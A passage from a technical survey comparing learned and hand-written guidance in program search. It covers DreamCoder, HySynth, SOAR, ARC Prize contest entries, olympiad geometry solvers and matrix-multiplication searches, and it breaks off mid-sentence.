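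PROSE's hand-written deduction thus helped far more on these tasks than the network did. Systems that relied mainly on neural predictions found the intended program from a single example in only 24% to 36% of the tasks. However, the deduction took years of engineering, and it works only for operations whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs.

### DreamCoder, with and without its network and its library

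DreamCoder improves its library of routines and its guiding network together, in a repeating cycle of one waking phase and two sleep phases (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020).

1. In the wake phase, the system tries to solve a batch of tasks. It tests programs in the order of probability that its network assigns them, and keeps up to five solutions for each task.
2. In the abstraction phase, it rewrites those solutions in equivalent forms and looks for pieces that recur. It adds a piece to the library if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together, which is the minimum description length principle again.
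3. In the dreaming phase, it assembles random programs from the library and runs them to create practice tasks. It then trains the network on solutions to these tasks and to the real ones, half and half.

The practice tasks are necessary because DreamCoder typically starts with only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train a network. They also train the guide on new library entries, which it has not seen before, because the next round of practice tasks uses those entries.

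The network reduces the number of plausible choices at each step, and the library reduces the number of steps. In one run, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then to find its largest element, then its *n*-th largest, and then to sort it. The sorting program has five function calls with the library and 32 without it. Finding the longer version by brute force would take over 10⁷² years, but DreamCoder found the shorter one in less than 10 minutes.

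The experiments compared the full system with versions that lacked either the network or the growing library. In the version of their paper for the programming-languages conference PLDI, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) report that the full system learned to solve nearly 100% of new tasks in two areas, drawing pictures with a simulated pen and planning how to build towers of blocks. Neither reduced version got past 60% in either area. Training took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. In the other four areas, which included list processing and text editing, the full system did at least as well as every alternative.

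The network and the library helped each other, since systems with a network ended up with deeper libraries, in which routines call other routines. Removing one part therefore also weakens the other, so the ablations can't separate their contributions. One comparison in the 2020 paper separates them even less, because it measures the combined effect of the library and the network. The system solved 3.7% of a set of text-editing problems within 10 minutes before any learning, and 79.6% afterwards.

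The choice of test tasks also favoured the learned parts. For list processing, Ellis and colleagues removed 31 test problems that plain enumeration could solve within 10 minutes. This makes sense for comparing methods on hard problems, but it makes the results overstate how often a search needs learning.

In one experiment, DreamCoder had to solve 20 introductory programming exercises, starting with little more than the basic operations of the programming language Lisp as it was in 1959. The researchers left out its neural network because they thought it would be of little use with so few problems. After about five days on 64 processors, or about a year of processor time in total, the system had solved all 20 and built up most of the standard toolkit for working with lists. It still learned this library from data.

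### Turning a language model's guesses into weights

DreamCoder and DeepCoder need a new network for every DSL. A large language model has already been trained on a great deal of code, but it often makes mistakes in an unfamiliar DSL. Its wrong programs can still contain the right operations. In one ARC task, every grey object takes the colour of a neighbouring single cell. GPT-4o wrote ten programs for this task, all incorrect. Nearly all of them included the operations for recolouring an object, reading a colour and finding a neighbour, and none included irrelevant ones such as moving or rotating.

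Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *HYSYNTH*, used these guesses to guide a bottom-up search, which builds small expressions first and combines them into larger ones. Such a search reuses each expression in many places, so it can't consult a language model that needs to see the whole program from left to right. Their system, HySynth, reduces the model's guesses to a table of probabilities. It counts how often each operation occurs in the sampled programs and computes

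probability = (count + 1) / (total count + number of operations).

Adding 1 to each operation's count keeps every operation available to the search, as mixing a guide with a uniform policy does. In a DSL of 20 operations, one that accounts for 30 of 100 uses gets a probability of 31/120, or about 26%, and one that never occurs gets 1/120, or just under 1%. The search gives each operation a penalty that rises as its probability falls, and tests the programs with the lowest penalties first. For the task with grey objects, the unguided search tested about 450,000 programs in 4.5 minutes before it found the answer, while the guided search needed about 220,000 programs and one minute.

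The full test had 299 tasks: 160 ARC puzzles about objects, 70 text manipulations and 69 tasks involving tensors (tables of numbers). Each search had 10 minutes per task, and GPT-4o supplied 100 sample programs. HySynth solved 58% of the tasks, the same search with all operations weighted equally solved 40%, and GPT-4o's samples without any search solved 2%. On the text tasks, GPT-4o solved nothing by itself but helped the search solve five times as many as it did unguided. With 10 samples instead of 100, HySynth solved at most five fewer tasks in any of the three areas.

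GPT-4o solved 2% of these puzzles without search, which suggests that it hadn't memorized their solutions, though many of the puzzles could be in its training data. Barke and colleagues also warn that samples full of irrelevant operations can make the guided search slower than an unguided one.

The unguided search solved 40%, which is high for a method that Chollet's argument expects to fail on all but short programs. The search merged expressions that gave the same results on the examples, and on ARC tasks it looked separately for the change to make and the objects to change. With these two unlearned techniques and no help from GPT-4o, it beat ARGA, an earlier ARC solver. The DSL was also small, with 20 operations and 50 constants and variables for ARC, and the test used only ARC puzzles that suited the DSL.

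### SOAR, a guide that trains on its own searches

Greenblatt's experiment with GPT-4o on ARC left open whether anyone could train a better guide than an off-the-shelf language model. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) tried to train one. Their system, SOAR, has a language model write Python programs and then trains the model on those programs.

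For each ARC task, the model first writes 3,000 programs. It then makes 3,000 attempts to repair programs, each time given the program's wrong output. A selection rule chooses which programs to repair, favouring those that get more of the examples right but leaving some room for exploration, much as Monte Carlo tree search does. The programs then vote on the answer, with more weight for those that do better on the examples.

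Most of these programs are wrong, so there are few correct solutions to train on. SOAR therefore changes the task to fit the program. In the toy puzzle, *crop*, *turn*, *recolour* is a wrong answer, but it correctly solves a new puzzle that uses the grids it produces as the outputs. Any failed program that runs can provide a solved puzzle in this way. Chollet had imagined training a guide on millions of successful searches, and SOAR also uses the unsuccessful ones.

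The table shows the percentage of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 that each model solved. The last two columns use the same search, before and after training.

| Model (billions of parameters) | One program | 6,000 programs | 3,000 programs and 3,000 repairs | Same, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder (7) | 1.0 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder (14) | 1.0 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 42.8 |
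| Qwen-2.5-Coder (32) | 1.5 | 12.9 | 25.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 (72) | 1.8 | 18.5 | 25.6 | 44.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 (123) | 2.5 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 45.5 |

SOAR's best result, 52%, came from pooling all five models' programs, a total of 30,000 per task. Most of the improvement from training came from four rounds on the separate public training tasks. Two more rounds on the evaluation tasks, without their answers, added 3 to 5 percentage points.

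Every model in the table is already a trained network before SOAR starts, so this experiment compares a moderately good guide with a better one and doesn't test search without a guide. It is most useful for comparing a better guide with a longer search. The smallest model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per task. Pourcel and colleagues also gave the version without SOAR's training 12,600 attempts, which matches the computation for one round of search, training and renewed search, but the SOAR-trained version did far better.

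That comparison covers only the first round. In each of four rounds, five models each generated up to 6,000 programs for each of 400 training tasks. That is as many as 48 million programs in total, and the final models learned from a selection of them. This much computation makes sense for a system that will face many more tasks of the same kind, which is Jones's argument for training over search in Hex. The gains also shrank with each round, so training raised the level at which the search stopped improving, but the search still stopped improving.

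### Familiar pieces in unfamiliar combinations

In most of these experiments, the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks. DeepCoder used one generator for both its training and test programs, and Vijayakumar and his co-authors divided a single collection of customers' tasks into training and test sets. DreamCoder did the same with several of its collections. These experiments show that a guide helps with more tasks of the kind it was trained on, but Chollet's argument is about kinds it has not seen.

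Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, designed an experiment to separate the two. He trained networks on 14 kinds of ARC-like task, made by combining operations such as recolouring, flipping and moving shapes. He then tested them on seven kinds that combined the same operations in new ways, some of which needed much longer programs than any in training. Every method had three minutes per task on one graphics card, about the average an ARC contest allowed.

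His own system, GridCoder 2, builds a program one instruction at a time. It runs each instruction and shows the resulting grid to the network, which then proposes the next instruction. This is called execution-guided synthesis, and it gives the search something like a board position to look at. Ouellette compared it with four alternatives:

- an earlier version of GridCoder, which doesn't run unfinished programs and uses a different DSL
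- the network from GridCoder 2 without any search, always taking its most probable instruction
- test-time training, using the method that came second in the 2024 ARC contest, with a small language model that predicts the output grid directly
- an open-source copy of AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by repeated revision, with GPT-4.1 mini as its language model.

GridCoder 2 outperformed all four at composing new solutions. The comparison with the bare network is the clearest because only the search differed, and it supports the claim that a learned guide needs explicit search on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison with the earlier GridCoder is less clear because the DSL changed along with the feedback. The copy of AlphaEvolve solved only the most trivial tasks. On one task, it soon found that the shape needed a new colour, but never found that the shape also had to move to the right.

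The test-time training model was trained on 800,000 example pairs, compared with 200,000 for GridCoder 2. Ouellette concludes that test-time training succeeds in ARC contests mainly by drawing out knowledge that a model already has. He also objects that earlier evidence that it can handle new kinds of task came from a pretrained model and public puzzles, so the training data might have overlapped with the test. His own version avoids this problem by starting from random weights, but his model had only half a billion parameters. A much larger pretrained model might have more useful knowledge to draw out.

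Ouellette left out an unguided search because he judged that the DSL allowed too many programs to search in three minutes. He was probably right, but without that baseline his experiment doesn't measure how much the guide contributed. The DSL also contained every primitive needed for the seven new kinds of task. These tasks were new in the way the kaleidoscope hypothesis describes, because they combined old primitives in a new order. No program search in the comparison that relied on the DSL could have solved a task that needed a primitive the DSL lacked.

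GridCoder 2 also had a fallback for when the network was overconfident. If it ran out of programs to which the network gave a reasonable probability, it restarted the search and added some probability to randomly chosen options at the first step. This solved three more test puzzles, so the network had occasionally given the correct first step too little probability.

### What a search adds to a strong model

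The same experiments also show how much search adds when the guide is already good. In SOAR's table, models that wrote one program per task solved 1% to 2.5% of the tasks. Search with repairs raised that to between 14% and 26% before any further training.

Stronger models solved many more tasks with a single program per task. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 21%, and the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38%, which is more than any of the five untrained models solved with 6,000 programs per task. Pourcel and his co-authors didn't run their search with these stronger models because of the cost, so it's unclear from their results whether search adds less as models improve. The models also date from 2025 and are well behind current ones.

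AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch are better-known cases of search around a strong model. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, and a language model modifies some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results, and the cycle repeats. Unlike in SOAR, the language model doesn't learn from the search. Researchers can therefore test how much the evolutionary procedure helps by keeping the same model and replacing the procedure with something simpler.

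*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports such tests for an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, using a 30-billion-parameter model on AlphaEvolve's own benchmark problems. One problem is to fit circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With 26 circles, a naive baseline eventually matched the full system but needed more than twice as many evaluations. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result, with a sum of 2.93956 against 2.93794. The improvement is about 0.06%, which matters for a mathematical record but is small given the complexity of the system.

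In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared two simple methods with popular code-evolution systems in four areas: mathematical bounds, heuristics for optimisation problems, machine-learning competitions and the design of "scaffolds", the software that organises a language model's work on a task. The simple methods matched or beat the elaborate ones in all four. The researchers conclude that the setup around the search matters more than the search procedure. For scaffolds, they found that evaluations were so noisy that every automated search chose designs that performed worse than a simple majority vote.

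This is evidence against complicated searches, but it doesn't show that search is useless. In SOAR's table, writing 6,000 programs independently and checking them all, which is about the simplest search possible, solved 5 to 13 times as many tasks as a single attempt. Repairing programs added up to 12 percentage points with the same number of attempts. Code evolution also tends to work on problems with a graded score, such as packing circles, where a slightly better packing counts as progress. On an ARC task, by contrast, a program that gets most cells right may be no closer to the rule.

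*CVEvolve* (2026) gives the language model more control over the search. In both CVEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, a model proposes programs and a computer scores them. OpenEvolve goes through the same fixed stages in every round, whereas CVEvolve lets the model decide when to inspect the data, when to test and what to try next. Within a round, the model can also write its own tests and revise its program as often as it likes. On one scientific data-processing task, CVEvolve's best program had an error of 0.12 on held-out data, compared with 0.23 for OpenEvolve, which had stopped improving by the end of its 500 rounds. The comparison comes from the CVEvolve paper itself and covers only that task.

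## Searches that succeed without learning

DeepCoder, DreamCoder and SOAR show that learned guidance can help a search, but not that a search needs it. The best evidence that it doesn't comes from ARC puzzles, olympiad geometry and fast methods for multiplying matrices, where programs with no trained parts have at some point matched or beaten learned systems.

### The winner of the 2020 ARC contest

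The first ARC contest ran on the data-science platform Kaggle in 2020 and, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, drew 913 teams. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competes under the name icecuber, won it by solving about a fifth of the hidden tasks. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, explain how his program works. Wind wrote 42 functions that turn one grid into another, for example by cropping it or filling in the inside of a shape. Some functions have a variant for each colour, so the DSL has 142 operations in total. For each task, the program works as follows:

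1. It converts the colours to a standard form and guesses the size of the output grid.
2. It applies every operation to all the input grids at once, including the test input, and then applies further operations to the results, up to four in a row.
3. It stores each distinct result only once. Rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original, so the search doesn't continue from there.
4. It compares the stored results with the example outputs. If one matches them all, the program already has its answer, because it has transformed the test input in the same way.
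5. If nothing matches, it looks for results that get parts of the output right and lays them on top of each other, treating the background as transparent.
6. It ranks the candidates by simplicity and submits the best three.

A DSL of 142 operations allows about 409 million chains of up to four steps. Testing them all at a million a second takes seven minutes, and adding a fifth step takes another 16 hours. Wind's program stores at most about ten million results, partly because so many chains produce the same grid. His main contribution was choosing operations powerful enough that four are often sufficient. DreamCoder's library also shortens programs, but DreamCoder discovers its routines, whereas Wind wrote his by hand.

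Bober-Irizar and Banerjee compared this program with two learned systems on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. One was their own version of DreamCoder, with a DSL of 77 operations, some adapted from Wind's. The other was GPT-4, which wrote the output grid directly. Each system had three attempts per test input.

| System | Training tasks solved (of 400) | Evaluation tasks solved (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
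| Wind's program | 209 | 160 |
| DreamCoder | 70 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 32 |
| All three combined | 228 | 161 |

DreamCoder solved almost twice as many tasks in the same time with its guiding network as without it. But it still solved far fewer than a search with no network and better operations, and it solved only four training tasks that Wind's program did not. On the evaluation tasks, the two learned systems together solved only one task that Wind's program did not. Wind's program solved 160 tasks, or 40% of the set, which is more than any of the five language models in SOAR solved with 6,000 programs per task before SOAR trained them.

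Wind scored 20.6% on the hidden tasks, about half his score on the public ones. The hidden tasks may have been harder, or his operations may have suited the public tasks better because he could look at those tasks while writing the operations.

Other contestants had thought of different operations. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) reports that the top two programs solved 21% and 19% of the hidden tasks separately and about 31% together. According to Knoop and Chollet, an ensemble of hard-coded, brute-force searches from 2020 could solve nearly 50%. If that figure counts every task that any entry solved, it slightly overstates the method's performance, because a contestant has to choose which answers to submit. Even so, it means that hand-written operations and brute-force search were enough for almost half of a test that Chollet had designed to resist shortcuts.

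Knoop and Chollet took this as a reason to distrust brute force, because they count efficiency as part of intelligence. That is a fair objection to calling Wind's program intelligent, but it doesn't support the claim that search needs a *learned* guide, since the program found its answers within a contest's time limit without one.

Moskvichev and colleagues tested how well Wind's program handles individual concepts. They wrote ten new tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and gave each task three test inputs. The program got 77% of the inputs right for extending a line to a boundary but only 23% for copying. Averaged over the concepts, it scored 51%, GPT-4 scored 19% and people scored 91%. People scored at least 83% on every concept. The program's uneven results are what one would expect from a fixed list of operations, which covers some variations of an idea and misses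 others.

### Evolution with hand-written hints

AlexNot, the system that Case and Danger built to see how far a program can get without neural networks, solves 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks (13.33%) in ARC-AGI-2, which was supposed to be out of reach for this kind of search. It looks for the program that best compresses the examples, weighing each program's errors against its length. An evolutionary search proposes the programs, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge.

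The toy puzzle from the first section shows why such a score can steer a search. Suppose, for simplicity, that each operation and each wrong cell adds one point, and that lower scores are better. The program *crop* gets nine cells wrong across the two pairs, so it scores 10. Adding *recolour* leaves four wrong cells, for a score of 6. Inserting *mirror* between the two gives the right program, which scores 3. Each edit lowers the score, so a search that keeps the lowest-scoring program and tries small edits to it can find the answer without testing all 216 candidates. Longer puzzles don't always have a series of small edits that each lower the score.

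AlexNot uses 30 seconds of processor time per task, which costs $0.000035. Case and Danger report that it matches the scores of the top three contest entries of 2025 at less than a five-thousandth of their cost, but those entries were scored on private tasks and AlexNot on public ones. A designer who has seen the public tasks can write pattern-matchers that suit them, even unintentionally.

On Kaggle's hardware, AlexNot processes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes. Case and Danger used the rest of the 12 hours to run NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24%, and the combination scored 31.53% on the leaderboard. The leaderboard and the final contest ranking use different tasks, so the 7.5-point gap is only a rough measure of what AlexNot added. Case and Danger conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than separately, and say they don't want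 the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

The combination also falls far short of what is possible on contest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that a coding agent built on an open language model scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard. On ARC-AGI-2, unlearned search takes little compute and does better than many people expected, but it no longer competes with the strongest learned systems.

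FairlySymbolic, the evolutionary solver described in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, shows more clearly what the hand-written guidance does. Each candidate has three parts that evolve together: a parser that defines what counts as an object in the grid, a program of at most five rules that changes the objects, and a projector that draws the result. The solver compares each output with the target by the number, colour, shape and position of the objects, and by the number of wrong cells.

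The researchers weakened this guide in stages and ran each version for two minutes per task on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. With the full measure, the solver's best run solved 184 tasks. With a cruder measure, which only counted how many example pairs a program got exactly right, it solved 153, even though this measure was quicker to compute and left time for more generations. The solver therefore solved about 31 more tasks with the detailed measure, no part of which came from training. Random search, which draws new programs instead of modifying and combining the best ones so far, solved 107.

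### Olympiad geometry

Geometry offers a cleaner comparison because researchers have run learned and unlearned systems on the same 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 Trinh and colleagues presented AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind built from a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine starts with the facts in the problem and derives everything it can from them, using a fixed set of geometric rules and arithmetic on angles and ratios.

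Many geometry proofs need a point that isn't in the diagram. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, one can join the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner, which splits the triangle into two matching halves. A solver could add infinitely many points, and the engine alone has no way to choose among them. AlphaGeometry's language model, trained on 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs, proposes a point, and the engine then tries again.

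| System | What proposes new points | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | Nothing | 14 |
| The engine with hand-written rules | Rules by Trinh and colleagues | 18 |
| The engine with Wu's method | Nothing | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Language model | 25 |
| HAGeo | Rules by Duan and colleagues | 28 |

Two later results weakened the strong case for learning in Trinh and colleagues' comparison, where the language model solved seven more problems than their hand-written rules. Sinha and colleagues combined Wu's method, a 1970s technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations, with a symbolic engine like AlphaGeometry's. The combination solved 21 problems on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes each. In 2025 Duan and colleagues solved 28 with HAGeo, which adds points by heuristics and uses no neural network. They also found that adding points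 at random did about as well as a silver medallist.

The 2024 ablation compared a good language model with a rather weak set of rules, and better rules reversed the result. But the test had only thirty problems, and anyone writing heuristics in 2025 could study them first. Learned systems also improved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 27 for the first version.

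### Matrix multiplication

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Researchers have since looked for similar savings in larger matrices. AlphaTensor, which Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2022, applied AlphaZero's method to this search by treating it as a game in which each move adds one multiplication and the goal is to finish in as few moves as possible. For 5 × 5 matrices, it cut the record from 98 multiplications to 96 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it only matched the record of 98.

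Later that year Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer introduced a search that has no learned parts. It starts with a correct method and keeps rewriting it. Suppose the method uses the products *x* · *y* and *x* · *z*, and adds the first to output *u* and the second to output *v*. Because both contain *x*, the search can replace them with *x* · (*y* + *z*), which is added to *u*, and *x* · *z*, which is added to *v* and subtracted from *u*. This changes neither the outputs nor the number of multiplications. Kauers and Moosbauer call it a flip. After many random flips, two products sometimes have enough in common to merge into one, which saves a multiplication.

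Moosbauer and Arne Poole restricted the walk to methods with a certain symmetry, and in 2025 they reached 93 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices. Their method also works in ordinary arithmetic. The walk had almost no guidance, yet it beat a system that had trained for a long time by treating the problem as a game.

The walk visits only correct methods, so it never spends time on wrong answers, and a computer can make each flip very quickly. The intelligence is in the choice of search space, which people make. AlphaTensor, by contrast, had to build a correct method from nothing, one product at a time. Program search for ARC can't easily use the same approach, because nobody starts with a correct program that only needs shortening.

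### Where hand-written guidance runs out

People supplied the knowledge in all of these systems, and that work has its own limits. FairlySymbolic documents the process unusually well. It used the tasks of Moskvichev and colleagues to find what its solver could not do, and added operations until it could. The solver's score on those tasks rose from 36.9% to 99.4%. It also went from solving 73 to 110 of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which had not been targeted, but it stayed at 3 of 120 on ARC-AGI-2.

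Raising the limit from 14 to 64 minutes per task didn't help there either. The solver found programs that fit all the examples for ten tasks instead of seven, but still solved only three. AlexNot solved 16 tasks from the same set in 30 seconds each. The two systems differ in many ways, but the gap suggests that the hand-written parts matter far more than the length of the search.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee distinguish three ways a program search can fail, and better guidance doesn't fix all of them. The right program may not exist in the DSL. In one ARC-AGI-1 task, a grey region is a legend showing which colour to paint each object, and FairlySymbolic can't express that directly. The program may exist but take too long to find, which is the failure Chollet has in mind. Or the search may find a program that fits the examples by accident, and preferring simple programs helps less against this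 when the true rule is complex. Among FairlySymbolic's programs that fit every example, 95% of those with one rule also solved the test, but only 47% of those with four or more did.

A learned guide could help with the last two failures, and FairlySymbolic suggests training a network to estimate how many changes separate a program from a correct one. Language models can also help with the first, because they write in general languages such as Python, which can express any ARC rule. A search through random Python programs has no missing operations, as Bober-Irizar and Banerjee point out, but no computer could run it for long enough. Hand-written guidance has worked in small languages, but nobody has shown that it can guide a search through one as large as Python.

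The usual reply to this evidence is that it comes from closed domains. ARC's designers limited it to a short list of childhood concepts, olympiad geometry has a fixed stock of rules, and a flip is a single algebraic identity. A person can write down most of what matters in each. Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that searches like Wind's could extend to open-ended tasks, and Wind didn't think his program brought AGI any closer.

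Case and Danger also used a variant of AlexNot to rediscover known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy data. This extends their approach to a new kind of problem, but equations also have a small vocabulary. Nobody has a comparable vocabulary for writing a web browser or planning a company's finances.

Written and learned guidance are also becoming harder to distinguish. Case and Danger say that Claude, a family of language models, assisted with AlexNot's code and research. AlexNot runs without a neural network, but some of the knowledge in its code may have come from one. If language models can write good heuristics for a new domain on request, a search could follow rules written by a model instead of a person, and the learning would have happened before the search began.

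## Which methods won the ARC Prize contests

Wind won the 2020 contest without a trained network, but most other entrants had no good language model to use. The ARC Prize contests began in 2024 and repeated the test each year with better networks available. Kaggle runs every entry on the same hidden tasks with the same machines and time limit, so the contests work as a natural experiment. In 2024 and 2025 the winners used trained networks but did not search over programs. By 2026 a program-writing system ranked near the top.

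### 2024: two thousand programs per task

Greenblatt's experiment was the best-known program search of 2024. It scored 43% on ARC-AGI-1 with 2,048 GPT-4o programs per task. It ran outside the contest because it needed internet access to GPT-4o, and it appeared on a separate public leaderboard.

Knoop extended the trend to estimate that this method would need over 100 million programs per task to beat the benchmark. That is about 48,800 times the number Greenblatt used, or 15.6 doublings. If beating the benchmark means reaching 85%, the contest's target, the method must gain 42 points, or about 2.7 points per doubling.

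If GPT-4o writes a correct program for a task once in 1,000 tries, a few thousand samples will usually solve it, while a task it gets right once in a million tries needs a few million. Accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of the samples when each halving of these odds covers the same number of tasks, so that as many fall between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 as between one in a million and one in two million. GPT-4o then solves roughly three more tasks in every hundred with each doubling.

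By the same numbers, better guidance that made a model write correct programs 1,000 times as often on every task would add about 27 points with no extra samples, the same gain as ten doublings. That is a much more plausible way to reach 85% than sampling 100 million programs. Knoop's figure also depends on the line staying straight across nearly five more orders of magnitude, which nobody tested.

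### Writing the rule or predicting the answer

Greenblatt's system used induction, which in ARC research means finding a rule, usually a program, that explains the examples and applying it to the test input. The alternative is transduction, in which a network predicts the output grid directly. In the toy puzzle from the first section, an inductive solver finds the program *crop*, *mirror*, *recolour* and runs it, while a transductive solver writes the cells 0 0 3, 3 3 3 and 0 0 3 without stating a rule.

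Induction produces a program, which a computer can check by running it on the example pairs. Transduction has no such check, but it can handle rules that are easy to see and hard to write in code.

The ARChitects, who had the top score in the 2024 contest, used transduction. Their system scored 53.5 on the private set of ARC-AGI-1 (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*). It relied on test-time training, in which the network trains on practice puzzles made from the task itself. Suppose a task has three example pairs. The solver hides one pair's output, shows the network the other two pairs, and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the hidden output better. Hiding each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles. Rotating and mirroring the grids raises the number to 24, and swapping colours adds many more. The network then predicts the real test output.

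The system also searched, but over answers rather than programs. The ARChitects (2025) describe a depth-first search that finds every answer whose probability is above a threshold. The network writes a grid piece by piece, so the possible grids form a tree, and the search abandons a branch when the product of the probabilities along it falls below the threshold. Because the probabilities of all finished grids add up to at most 1, a search with a threshold of 10%, for example, can return at most ten grids.

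The system then chooses among the surviving grids by presenting the task in different orientations and multiplying the probabilities the network assigns to each grid. Suppose a wrong grid has a probability of 0.5 in the original orientation and 0.02 in the mirrored one, while the right grid has 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.01 and 0.06, so the system picks the right grid. It uses agreement between orientations because it has no verifier, but agreement only shows that the network is consistent, and the network may give a wrong grid a high probability in every orientation.

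So the 2024 winner used learned guidance and an explicit search, but no programs. Some entrants wanted to use both kinds of solver. In *Solution Summary*, ironbar (2025) planned to combine test-time training with program synthesis, arguing that people solve hard problems by trying something, learning from the failure and trying again, and that a system able to solve ARC would probably combine search and learning in the same way.

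### 2025: reasoning done in advance

The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2 and drew 1,455 teams. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set at about 20 cents per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%. No other team scored above 7%.

A team at the chipmaker NVIDIA built NVARC. According to NVIDIA, heavyweight methods such as long chains of thought did not fit into Kaggle's time limit, so the team did the complex reasoning beforehand. It used larger open models to generate many synthetic puzzles in stages, then trained small networks on them. During the contest, the networks only had to recognise patterns and adapt to each puzzle through test-time training. Nguyen and Trinh put NVARC's main network at no more than 4 billion parameters and its training data at 3.26 million samples, including altered copies of each puzzle.

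NVARC's design partly follows Chollet's argument. It used large models that reasoned slowly so that a small model could guess quickly, but it left out the explicit search over programs that, in his argument, corrects the guesses.

### Refinement loops

ARC Prize (2025) called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". A refinement loop repeatedly proposes a solution to one task, gets feedback on it and revises it. The clearest examples are program searches. E. Pang's system, which won a runner-up paper prize, evolves Python programs for each task and builds a library of reusable pieces as it goes. Of the 2025 prizewinners' methods, it is the closest to Chollet's growing library.

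Jeremy Berman also started by evolving Python programs, and scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes how he then replaced the Python with instructions in plain English. The new version reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per task, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. English can express rules that are hard to code, but a language model has to carry out the instructions and may make mistakes. The gain can't be credited to English alone, because the models also improved a great deal between the two versions.

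Other refinement loops work on numbers inside a network. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the first paper prize in 2025. It has only 7 million parameters and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It keeps a current answer *y* and a set of working numbers *z*, and improves both for a puzzle *x* by applying one small network *f* over and over:

*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), several times in a row

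*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*), once

The model repeats this for up to 16 rounds. Training compares the answer with the correct one along the way, so the network learns to make corrections as well as first guesses. On a new puzzle, TRM refines its answer without proposing separate candidates or using a verifier between rounds.

TRM's successors have raised its scores mostly on ARC-AGI-1, the easier test. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 for a version with TRM's two-block network. A related model with four blocks and twice as much training got 53.8% and 16.0% with a single guess per puzzle.

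CompressARC trains a randomly initialised network on each puzzle, without any pretraining. The network has 76,000 parameters, about a hundredth as many as TRM. CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, using the earlier formula *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*) with the network as the model. One part of the loss penalises the network for storing information, and the other for every cell it gets wrong. Memorising the example grids would make the first part large, so gradient descent pushes the network towards regularities that explain several grids at once.

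CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one ordinary graphics card. At that speed, the 240 hidden tasks of a contest would take 80 hours on one card or 20 hours on four, both over the 12-hour limit. CompressARC scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

Those scores are low, but CompressARC had only a handful of example pairs per puzzle, and Chollet argues against gradient descent partly because it needs dense examples. Wind's brute-force program scored about the same on the hidden tasks in 2020. Gradient descent on a compression objective can evidently do some of what Chollet assigns to discrete search, at least on the easier puzzles.

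### 2026: four teams pass 85%

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contests on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. The winning score a year earlier was 24%. The two Kaggle contests, one for ARC-AGI-2 and one for ARC-AGI-3, together drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries.

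In late 2025 ARC Prize had written that existing methods could reach 85% accuracy with engineering alone, but that reaching it *efficiently* would take new science. The four teams met the target within the contest's computing limits, so either the new science arrived within a year or efficiency also required only engineering.

Faisal credits the year's progress in general to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which is too broad to say how Chen's system searched. Frieder gives a more detailed account of a highly ranked system, the coding agent that scored 87.22% on the leaderboard. It works roughly as follows:

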